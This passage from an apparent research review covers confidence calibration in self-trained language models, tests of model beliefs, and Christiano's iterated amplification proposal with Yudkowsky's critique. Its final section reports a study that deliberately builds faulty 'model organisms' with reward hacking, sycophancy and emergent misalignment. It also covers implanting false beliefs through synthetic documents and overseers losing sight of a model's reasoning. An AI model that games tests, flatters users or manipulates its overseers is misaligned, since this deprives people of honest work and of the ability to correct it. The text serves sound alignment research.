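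Three remedies kept overall confidence close to accuracy but did not clearly improve AUROC. The focal loss and the two-sample method improved AUROC but made the model underconfident. Combining the focal loss with rescaling corrected most of the underconfidence and kept the AUROC improvement. The effects are small, and the comparison of remedies covers one small model.

The nearly unchanged AUROC weakly supports the view that the model already held its answers. The drop among the most confident answers is slight evidence against it. Neither result is much evidence about voting, which pushes the model in a consistent direction.

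### Overconfidence from repeated revision

A model can also become overconfident without any change to its weights. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions, then criticize and revise their own answers over several rounds. Calibration error tended to rise, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were right less often than in the first.

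Most of these rounds used only prompts. The experiment also fine-tuned models, but on an existing set of self-correction examples, not on selected answers from the models. Fine-tuning improved the calibration of the weaker model, Llama 2, but worsened that of a version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The experiment shows that reviewing its own work can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, but it doesn't measure the effect of retraining a model on answers chosen by vote.

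Huang, Li and colleagues also tried correcting confidence before, during and after the revisions. In their abstract, they recommend correcting it in every round, but in their results, a single correction at the end gave a much lower calibration error than the other two approaches.

### Teaching a model to state its doubt

Rescaling can restore the right overall level of confidence, but a user who reads only the answer won't see that confidence. The training data could instead include a confidence level with each answer, so the model learns to answer "A, 50%" rather than "A".

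Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state its confidence in its answers. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and counted how many were correct. The training data paired the model's most common answer to each question with a confidence based on that count, from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all ten were. The method needs an answer key because it counts correct samples rather than matching ones.

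Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, and it failed. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. Almost every question that passed the filter had a confidence target near 95%, so the model did not learn when to state low confidence. Training on verified answers usually filters the data in the same way.

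Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, including those with a wrong majority answer, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. The model effectively stated only two confidence levels, and it was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. A control trained with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so the model had learned more than a format. Cacioli stresses that the successful version was added afterward and tested on one small model, so the result needs repeating.

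Reinforcement learning can reward honest doubt directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give an answer and a stated confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

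p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. In the running example, if the model's probabilities are accurate, answering A with 50% confidence gives an average reward of 0.25, answering B with 30% confidence gives 0.09, and answering A with 100% confidence gives 0.

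The choice of penalty matters because with the logarithmic score, another standard penalty for forecasts, the model would do better to give an absurd answer with 0% confidence than to give A with 50% confidence. The absurd answer is certain to be wrong and gets 0, while A gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed, and separately on math problems. The table compares their reward with an ordinary reward for correct answers.

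| Training | Accuracy, same subject | ECE, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, paragraph test | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Paragraphs, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Paragraphs, correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Before training, mathematics test | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
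| Mathematics, correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The ordinary reward improved calibration on the training subject, because accuracy rose toward the model's already high confidence, but worsened it on other subjects. The new reward gave much lower calibration errors in both settings while reducing accuracy only slightly, though its errors of 0.21 and 0.25 on other subjects are still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model trained with the ordinary reward was asked to analyze its uncertainty first, its error on the paragraph test fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

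Damani and colleagues also checked whether the stated confidences were consistent with each other. If only one answer can be correct, the confidences for different answers should add up to at most 100%. A model that gives answer A 90% on one run and answer B 80% on another has a total of 170%. After training with the new reward, the totals were close to 100% on the paragraph test. On other subjects they often exceeded 100%, though by less than with the ordinary reward.

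Stated confidence can also improve a vote. Damani and colleagues got more accurate results by weighting each vote by its stated confidence than by counting votes or taking the most confident response. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which uses self-distillation to teach the model to state its confidence, also found that weighted votes were more accurate than plain counts, but that picking the most confident sample was not.

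The reward would not work if a vote replaced the answer key, because the model would learn only to predict the vote. With a large vote, A matches the majority almost every time, so the model would get the highest reward by stating 100% confidence in A, even though it originally gave A on only half of its runs. To preserve the original doubt without an answer key, a developer could record the vote shares before training and use them as fixed targets.

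### One degree of belief behind many responses

A model's stated confidences could be well calibrated and still have no effect on its decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single degree of belief can explain a model's responses to many prompts. If it can, an interpretationist has good reason to say the model has that belief.

The study used three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result. The model received 16 separate prompts for each of 500 cases of each kind. In three of them, it had to state how likely the claim was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept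 a bet.

Twelve of the decisions were four decisions, each presented in three ways. For example, one version might say to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%. Another might say that missing a case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, and a third might offer a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 15% and wants the best average result should say yes to all three, or no to all three if the threshold is 20%.

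Let z be the model's degree of belief in the claim. Smolin and Wilder assume that the chance of a yes to decision j follows

logit P(yes to j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit means the log-odds. The value of α_j determines how high z must be before a yes becomes likely, and β_j determines how sharply the responses change around that point. Because β_j is positive, a stronger belief can never make a yes less likely. Without restrictions like these, a single number could encode almost any behavior and the test would be empty.

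They estimated α_j and β_j from some of the cases. In new cases, they worked out z from the three likelihood responses and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood responses. They scored the predictions by how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5.

The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. The weakest models scored much lower. For the best models, the equations also made accurate predictions for kinds of question and ways of presenting a decision that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit them. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

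For the best models, the probability stated in reply to one prompt had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses. This is more encouraging than the finding in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that reported beliefs never fully accounted for actions. Weaker models responded differently to equivalent decisions, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on a stated threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, mostly avoided this inconsistency.

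The results support attributing beliefs to capable models, but they don't show where the beliefs came from or whether they are true. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that these are beliefs.

The same paper also tests whether a belief belongs to the model's weights or to a single conversation. For 30 cases of each kind, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each produced five lines of reasoning per case and were asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. In a larger version of the experiment, responses from one conversation helped predict decisions in another, but responses from the same conversation as a decision usually predicted it better. The weights therefore seem to give all conversations similar starting beliefs,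 which then develop differently in each one.

### How deeply trained-in facts go

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the claim in the prompt, editing particular weights, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated the claim as established fact, mixed with ordinary web pages.

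They measured three aspects of what they call belief depth:

- Generality: whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: whether the model keeps the claim when told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
- Internal representation: whether a probe for true statements also classifies the claim as true.

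Prompting changed the model's behavior, but the model often gave up the claim under pressure. Editing the weights rarely affected related tasks. Training on documents worked much better. The models used most of the claims in related tasks and defended them in debate, and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance and used this rule in physics problems, but marked the rule as false when asked to find errors in a text. This is an in-between belief in Schwitzgebel's sense. A stricter probe, built to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, identified most of the false claims. It missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about slightly earlier events. The probe may also respond to the style of the documents,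 so flagging a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

These results suggest opposite predictions for training on selected answers. Claims the model already finds plausible become deeper beliefs, and an answer that wins a vote is one the model already tends to give, so training on it might produce a deep belief. But Slocum and colleagues also found that much of their success came from the variety of the documents, and that training on paraphrases generalized less well. Voted answers are less varied than those documents because each usually responds to one question in one wording, so training on them might also generalize less well.

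### A test before and after training

Neither Smolin and Wilder nor Slocum and colleagues compared a model before and after it trained on its own voted or verified answers. Researchers could use both sets of tests to make that comparison. They should choose a capable model, because weak models' responses hardly fit a single degree of belief even before this training.

The kidney and Werewolf cases would suit the experiment because their true answers are on record and can be used to verify the model's answers. The researchers would first ask the model a direct yes-or-no question about each case many times and record the vote share. They would also estimate the model's degree of belief from its decisions alone. They would then select cases with fairly close votes, including many in which the majority was wrong.

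Next, they would train separate copies of the model on the direct question only:

- one on the majority answers
- one on the verifier's answers
- one on unselected answers, to measure the effects of format and of self-training in general
- one on documents that take the majority answers for granted, to show what a deeply held answer looks like on these tests

Finally, they would repeat all the measurements, add Slocum and colleagues' challenges and follow-up tasks, and compare the results with those for similar cases left out of training.

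Suppose A is the majority answer in one of these cases, with about half of the votes, and B is its opposite. A bet that wins one point if A is right and loses four if A is wrong is worth taking only if you are more than 80% sure of A. The three views predict different results for this bet and the other tests.

| Test | The model gains a new belief | The model held the answer already | The model gains only a habit |
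|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A before training | Usually refuses | Usually accepts, even though its direct answers are split | No firm prediction |
| Bet on A after training on A | Accepts | Accepts, as before | Responds much as it did before |
| Equivalent bet on B after training on B | Accepts | Accepts less readily than the other copy accepts the bet on A | Responds much as it did before |
| Fit between one degree of belief and all the responses | Stays good | Stays good | Gets worse, because only the direct answer moves |
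| Challenge from another model | Keeps the answer | Keeps it more firmly where its lead was wide | Gives up narrow and wide winners equally readily |

The first row matters most for the view that the model already held the answer, because it tests for a hidden conviction before training could create one. The results could also be mixed if, for example, the model accepts the bet but abandons A when challenged.

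The researchers would have to judge coherence and accuracy separately. If a model is certain of A in every response, its responses perfectly fit a single degree of belief, even if A is false and the original vote was close. The researchers would also need a balanced set of cases, because a model that had started saying yes to everything would look consistent too.

A version of the branching test could show whether the trained model's weights now hold a firm belief in A. The researchers would save lines of reasoning that led the untrained model to B, place them in the trained model's context and ask it to make decisions. If the weights do hold that belief, the model should bet on A despite the old reasoning. If it bets on B, training has mainly changed which line of reasoning the model tends to follow in new conversations.

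## The proposal to align AI by repeated amplification and distillation

The methods described so far train a model on selected answers to make it more accurate. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar loop for building "aligned" AI systems, meaning ones that try to do what people want, even when they outperform people. People can't demonstrate tasks that are too hard for them or reliably grade the results. His proposal, called iterated amplification or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), therefore gets its training signal from a person working with many copies of the current system.

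### Building a hard answer from easy ones

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019, first posted in 2016) gives the example of a system A that can't determine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks A three easier questions: how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). From the answers, the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and A together form an amplified system, A⁺, which can answer a question that A alone can't.

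A⁺ may take a day to do what A attempts in a second. Distillation then trains a new, fast system to give A⁺'s answers directly, and in the next round the person works with copies of the new system. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the proposal, writes the loop as

A_{n+1} = Distill(Amplify(H, A_n))

where H is the person, who takes part in every round. If A₀ is useless and H consults two copies per round, then A₁ imitates one person working alone, A₂ imitates a team of three and A_n a team of 2ⁿ − 1. After 20 rounds the imaginary team has over a million members, though each round needs only one person and two copies.

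The loop may still have limits, which Christiano calls obstructions. An obstruction divides possible systems into two groups so that amplification never leads from the first to the second. Suppose a person knows a secret yes-or-no answer for every string of bits, but takes in only one bit per second. If each round lasts N seconds, no number of rounds will reveal the answer for a string of N + 1 bits. Christiano thinks this would matter most if the missing information were about how to act effectively, because a rival system that had it could win.

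### The experiments of 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on five artificial problems, with a network X as the system in training. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. H answered sampled questions by choosing subquestions, reading X's answers to them and combining the results.
2. A second network, H′, learned to predict H's choices.
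3. H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with X's help.
4. X learned to give the final answers directly.

At first X answered at random, so H could answer only the questions that required no help from X. Once X had learned to answer those, H could use its help to answer slightly harder ones.

In one task, X saw a rule σ that moves each of up to 64 items to a new position, and had to say where an item ends up after as many as 63 moves. H split the question in half with the identity

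σ^{2k}(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

H followed an item through 40 moves by asking where it would be after 20, then where 20 more moves would take an item from that position. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and working out a variable's value from a chain of definitions.

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples, while the loop needed H to split only 6,000 to 24,000 questions per task. X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level easier, because it needed several subanswers to be correct at once.

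The experiments used a hand-written program as H instead of a person, and a vocabulary of only 10 to 30 symbols. They therefore show that the loop can be stable when somebody already knows how to split the problem, but not whether people can split real problems, such as comparing two designs for a transit system, one of the paper's examples. Christiano and Amodei, announcing the work for OpenAI, called it preliminary and expected later versions to include human feedback.

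### The argument by induction

The safety argument for the loop has the form of a mathematical induction:

- Start: the first system, A₀, is aligned.
- Amplification: if A_n is aligned, then a person working with many copies of A_n forms an aligned system.
- Distillation: if that system is aligned, then so is A_{n+1}, which learns from its output.
- Conclusion: every later system is aligned, however capable it becomes.

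The first premise looks easy to satisfy because A₀ can be weak. A critic can reply that any learner good enough to imitate a person may already be able to develop its own goals. The second premise requires that combining well-meaning copies never creates an aim that none of them had. This is plausible as long as each copy does a small job, such as estimating a cost, and the person understands how the jobs fit together.

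The third premise depends on whether a model trained on a system's answers comes to share the system's beliefs and aims. Training directly changes only what the model outputs, while the premise is about what the model is trying to do. If the model learns only a habit of answering, it will match the system on familiar questions but may not on the less familiar ones it will face as an assistant in the next round. For the loop to work, the model therefore needs the coherent, general dispositions that a dispositionalist would count as belief, and similarly stable aims.

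Small doubts about the premises also compound. If each amplification and each distillation independently has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives 50 rounds (100 steps) is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Christiano's main evidence that such a loop can work was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which used expert iteration to learn from its own search. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) presents the program as a proof of concept. Christiano accepts that this kind of search would not preserve alignment if it were used to pursue a simple goal in the real world, but he hopes that letting an almost aligned system "think longer" would preserve it.

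AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that people measure success at Go on a single scale and often don't distinguish alignment from capability. A stronger Go program is better at what its makers wanted, so success at Go can't show that alignment, as a separate property, would survive repeated amplification and distillation.

Go also has rules that decide who has won. A commenter on Christiano's essay noted that even a simulated game between two bad players produces a winner, which gives the program a signal that a person questioning an assistant doesn't have. A reply, apparently by Christiano, agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and said that this had partly motivated the 2018 experiments. Those experiments removed the outside objective, but H's ways of splitting questions were correct by design, which provided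 much of the grounding that the rules provide in Go.

### Voting, filtering and splitting

Voting and filtering also combine many runs, so they are forms of amplification in a broad sense. But if A answers "I don't know" to the salt question every time, a vote over 1,000 runs returns "I don't know", and a verifier has no answer to accept. If the question is split into easier ones, three runs are enough to reach the answer.

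| Method | How it combines runs | Can it give an answer that no run gave? | What decides which answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote training | Counts matching answers | No | How often the model gives each answer |
| STaR, without hints | Keeps answers that match a key | No | The answer key |
| AlphaGo Zero | Searches ahead in simulated games | Yes | The rules of Go |
| Iterated amplification | Splits a question and combines the subanswers | Yes | The person's way of splitting and combining |

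STaR and majority-vote training share the proposal's loop but have a weaker amplification step. *Mind the Gap* (2024) studies the general method, in which a model checks its own outputs, filters or reweights them, and trains on the result. The filter limits how much the model can improve this way. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, harsimony (2022) argued that a model trained on filtered stories will probably improve only until the filter can't distinguish between its stories. The proposal amplifies a model by splitting up tasks, so improvement is limited by what people can usefully divide and put back together.

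Splitting a question doesn't remove the limit on information that Huang, Block and colleagues describe. A already contained the figures for salt and sugar. The person chose the questions and made the comparison at the end, and distillation can teach the next system to do both.

The contrast is less sharp for models that reason in writing, because they can split a question into parts within a single run. Training such a model to answer immediately, without the written reasoning, therefore distills a small decomposition, although the attempt to do this for grade-school math problems failed.

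Readers noticed this similarity when Huang and colleagues published their results on majority-vote training. In a forum thread about the paper, one commenter compared "asking the LLM to reason about its inputs and then training on the conclusion" with Christiano's plan, in which simulated humans do the reasoning. The commenter thought the analogy held to the extent that the model simulates a human, and also called the result "a great chance for IDA skeptics to try to empirically demonstrate issues".

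Others in the thread were already worried that the method had no answer key. One compared it to an elementary school child learning math by practicing whatever feels right. Another guessed that a roughly accurate picture of the world becomes more accurate when training forces it to be consistent. A third asked whether the gains would continue over many rounds. Experiments have since supported both sides, because accuracy rises at first but often collapses if training on votes continues over many problems.

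### Keeping errors from accumulating

Splitting a question into parts makes the answer less reliable if one wrong part can make the whole answer wrong. With ten parts that are each wrong 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong up to 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of the time. Further rounds compound the errors, so even a very reliable first system could lead to one that almost always fails.

Christiano's remedy, which he calls reliability amplification, is closely related to voting. Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves or rejects every proposal, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy has a small probability ε of being malicious, the probability of one bad copy is about 3ε and the probability of two is only about 3ε². When one copy is bad, the method helps only if the two good copies can recognize each other's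 proposals better than chance, because a random choice among the three would leave the failure rate at ε.

The arithmetic is simplest for a question with two possible answers and a plain majority vote. If each copy errs independently with probability e, a vote of three errs when two or three copies do:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%. But distillation is imperfect too. If it adds 2 percentage points in each round, then

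e_{k+1} = 3e_k² − 2e_k³ + 0.02

The error rate falls from 10% to 4.8%, 2.7% and then 2.2%, and settles near 2.1%. Distillation causes almost all of the remaining error, because the vote removes most of the earlier error.

The rate stops changing when

e(1 − e)(1 − 2e) = 0.02

This equation has a second solution at about 46%, and a system that starts with a higher error rate gets worse with each round. The left side never exceeds 0.096 when e is below one half, so if distillation adds more than 9.6 percentage points of error per round, the error rate climbs past one half from any starting point.

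The calculation above leaves out splitting. If each answer needs ten correct parts and three copies of the whole process vote, an error rate of 1% per part becomes 9.6% after splitting and 2.6% after the vote, so the round makes the system less reliable. An error rate of 0.1% per part becomes 1.0% and then 0.03%, so the round makes the system more reliable. The break-even error rate is about 0.35% per part. This fits Christiano's claim that the two kinds of amplification can together raise both capability and reliability if the initial error rate is low enough.

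Distillation is again the limiting step. With ten parts and a vote of three, the loop works only if distillation adds less than 0.09 points of new error per round, so adding 2 points would make it fail. A vote of 25 would bring the error rate back to about 2%, but it would require running the ten-part process 25 times for each training answer.

These figures assume independent errors. If every copy makes the same mistake on 4% of questions, voting can't remove those errors however many copies vote, and distillation trains them into the next system. Where each copy errs more than half the time, voting raises the error rate, for example from 60% to 64.8% with three votes. A reader of Christiano's post raised this problem, and Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate research problem, "security amplification". Copies of one language model share their weights and training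 data, so they are likely to share many mistakes. Shared mistakes already show up when voting lowers accuracy on hard multiple-choice questions.

Open-ended work brings further difficulties, and Christiano discusses several:

- Many good answers: suppose a system picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the good copies can't agree on an answer, nothing marks the bad one out, and the error rate stays at 1%.
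- Long plans: if three copies have different plans and the group follows one of them, the other two may be unable to take over when that copy fails. The copies would need to develop a plan they all understand.
- Unequal abilities: a bad copy that is much smarter than the good ones can propose actions whose flaws they don't notice.

Subanswers can also cause errors by contradicting each other, since votes on separate questions can conflict even when each copy's own answers are consistent. In the 2018 experiments, H returned a question mark when subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A person could do the same, but only after asking enough related questions to notice the conflict.

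### Whether good parts make a good whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimistic alignment plans, published detailed objections in 2018 together with Christiano's replies. His first objection is to the amplification premise. He argues that a system of well-meaning parts need not mean well as a whole. He compares such a system to John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following written rules. The system might understand Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes. Likewise, if people each work for one day and pass messages without seeing the overall plan, their good intentions may have no influence on the result.

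Yudkowsky asks whether a group of agents who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day could invent an advanced method for training neural networks without blindly operating a larger program that none of them understands. Christiano had posed a similar problem in 2016, in which a team must write a good textbook on general relativity although its members have never encountered calculus and each works for only one day. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem".

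Christiano replied that his argument never relied on good parts making a good whole. He thought a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimizes for the wrong result. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that don't introduce such optimization, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents could still carry out a misaligned search together, and that amplification works only if people can gain capability without such a search. He believed the disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it. The 2018 tasks can't settle it, because a program that could already split them controlled every step.

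Another objection is that the process has no outside standard. Suppose a network plays Go somewhat better when it runs for longer. A developer could train a second network to reach in one step what the first reaches in 100, then run the second for longer, and so on. If the original network's judgment stops improving at some point, the loop provides no way to determine whether further changes are better or worse.

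Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious limit, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually. Majority-vote training gives Yudkowsky some support. It rewards the model for agreeing with itself, so a model that learns to answer 1 to everything gets a perfect score. But amplification has a check that majority voting lacks, because a person reads the subanswers and can notice that 1 is absurd.

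### What distillation may fail to carry over

Yudkowsky found the idea of imitation promising because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's values and no hidden extra behavior. He contrasted this with training a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily check that the program solves the cube, but have a much harder time checking that it does nothing else, such as use the computer's memory to send phone signals. But he objected that exact imitation would require an extremely powerful AI, which would already be dangerous. If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on the kind of error. A slightly less intelligent copy of a good person might be safe, but a copy that human judges merely can't tell from a person might not be, because it could differ in any way the judges miss.

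Christiano agreed that the plan can't rely on perfect imitation. He proposed instead that a smarter, amplified overseer inspect the system during training, with some access to its internal reasoning, and that other methods be used to search for situations in which it behaves badly. He called both tasks hard and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

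The transit example shows how distillation could produce a different goal even if the learner is neither powerful nor deceptive. Suppose the person and the assistants compare designs by usefulness, cost and risk, and the safer design is also the cheaper one in nearly every training case. A new model that only preferred cheap designs would give the right answers in those cases, and the difference would appear only when a cheap design was unsafe. By then the model might be one of the assistants used in the next round.

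Christiano and colleagues say the training questions must also cover the subquestions. The same model would then learn to answer "Which design is safer?" separately from "Which is cheaper?", and simply favoring the cheaper design would fail on the first question. This makes the shortcut less likely, but the model could still answer each subquestion correctly and weigh the answers badly.

The risk probably also depends on the method of distillation. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would involve learning a reward from the amplified system and training the model to maximize it. Imitating a good overseer trains a model to reproduce the overseer's mistakes but not to look for new ones, whereas maximizing reward can reinforce any output that the overseer wrongly rates highly. Yudkowsky expected a system much smarter than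 its overseers to manipulate them into approving.

In the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one commenter called safe distillation the hardest part of the approach and doubted that a lab using only trusted training methods could keep up with one that used any method. The commenter gave a 10% chance that an aligned system of this kind would take at most five times as long to build as an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. Christiano had been much more optimistic, and the thread quotes him as saying in 2017 that the chance of the basic strategy eventually working was "perhaps as high as 50%". He also accepted, in his exchange with Yudkowsky, that a scheme that made AI even ten times slower would almost certainly fail, because less careful developers would overtake it.

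### Losing sight of the deliberation

When a person compares two transit designs with the help of assistants, they leave a record of every subquestion and subanswer. An overseer can read it and find, for example, that nobody asked about maintenance costs. In the 2018 experiments, H′ learned from such records, but X learned only from questions and final answers. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training" and expect the trained system to generally reach its answers in some other way.

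They consider this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But an overseer loses the reasons that came with the amplified system's answer, since the distilled system doesn't give them. After several rounds, even the amplified system's records become less informative, because each subanswer comes from a model whose reasons are hidden.

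Overseers have some ways to compensate. They can run the amplified process again on a sample of questions and compare its answers with the model's, though this only catches errors on the sampled questions. They can also train the model on the reasoning as well as the answer, as STaR and most majority-vote training do. But the written reasoning may look right without having produced the answer, as when a collapsed model reasoned correctly and still answered 0. Christiano suggested training a second system that shares weights with the first and explains the first system's decisions.

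### Reasoning models as a version of the loop

Christiano had led OpenAI's language-model alignment team and moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast. Reasoning models have since revived interest in repeated amplification and distillation, but mainly as a way to increase capability.

These models give better answers when they reason for longer, so a developer can have one model reason at length and train the next to get the same results with less reasoning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes using computation this way inside a lab from using it to serve customers. Ord writes that the effects of its use inside a lab could range from a revival of ordinary scaling to "a form of recursive self-improvement via iterated distillation and amplification". *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarizes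 the possible consequence as very rapid progress.

The writer gwern makes a similar claim about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, gwern argues that such a model is valuable largely as a source of training data for its successor, and less as a product, because each problem that o1 solves becomes a training example for o3. DeepSeek did something similar when it retrained its base model on correct responses from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

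Long reasoning is closer than voting to what Christiano meant by thinking longer, because the model can build on its own intermediate results. But a verifier or a trained grader determines which results count, and no person chooses the subquestions or combines the answers. The loop therefore lacks the human involvement that was supposed to keep each new system aligned. Its success with mathematics and code, like AlphaGo Zero's success at Go, supports the claim that repeated amplification and distillation can increase capability. It is little evidence for the inductive argument that each new system stays aligned if the previous one was, because a correct proof or a working program shows almost nothing about what the model would do with a task that nobody can check.

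Reasoning models keep some deliberation visible because they learn to write out their steps. The refinement gwern describes would remove part of it. Once o1 finds the right answer, a developer can cut the failed attempts from the transcript and train the next model on what remains. The new model then learns to go straight to the solution, so an overseer can no longer see which other approaches it might have taken or why it would have rejected them.

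## Which misbehavior survives selection and retraining

The inductive argument for iterated amplification assumes that a model trained on an aligned system's answers will be aligned too. Researchers can't yet build a system they know to be aligned, but they can test whether a known fault survives retraining. They train a model to misbehave, retrain it on answers drawn from its own output, and measure the fault again. If retraining preserved a model's dispositions, good and bad, the fault would stay about the same size.

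Africa and Mani (2026) ran this test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, for their paper *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters into 108 faulty versions, which they call "model organisms" after the animals biologists study in laboratories.

### Four faults and seven methods

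Each faulty model had one of four faults. The percentages give the average rate of misbehavior before retraining.

- Reward hacking (76.1%): the model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that only returns the outputs the tests expect.
- Emergent misalignment (18.0%): training on one kind of bad behavior spreads to other subjects. The models learned to give risky financial advice, then answered 56 open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and a rating below 30 counted as misaligned.
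- Spurious correlation (40.3%): the model relies on a pattern that holds only in its training data. In the training set of restaurant reviews, mentions of "ambiance" went with praise, and the test set reversed the pattern.
- Sycophancy (77.6%): the model agrees with users who are wrong. The models trained on about 20 problems in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.

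In a typical run, the faulty model answered 500 new prompts, one of the methods turned the answers into training data, and Africa and Mani fine-tuned the model on them. They call these methods "consistency training" because each one pushes a model to agree with itself. Five of the seven methods produce pseudo-labels:

- Self-confidence keeps the response with the highest average log-probability per token out of three samples.
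- Diverse decoding produces three responses in different ways, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps a response only if it agrees with the model's answer in at least one of two other formats.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its single response from 0 to 5, and puts the score in front of the response.

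The other two methods use pairs of prompts in which one prompt contains a cue that can trigger the fault, such as a user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same output with or without the cue, and activation consistency training (ACT) trains it to have the same internal activity.

None of the seven is a plain majority vote, and only the first three involve any selection. The study therefore tests self-training in a broad sense, and its results apply to voting only by analogy.

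### What fell and what rose

Africa and Mani found that emergent misalignment fell in 115 of 160 runs (72%), reward hacking in 111 of 175 (63%), spurious correlations in 86 of 173 (50%), and sycophancy in 43 of 174 (25%). They count all the other runs as increases, though these would include any run in which nothing changed. They report 602 runs in total, but their result tables cover 682, apparently because BCT and ACT had 80 runs each instead of 80 together.

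The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehavior, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. Africa and Mani ran the comparisons in the last two rows on four of these models. In one, the model trained on a single greedy answer to each prompt, with no selection. In the other, an external reward model picked the best of several responses.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
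|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
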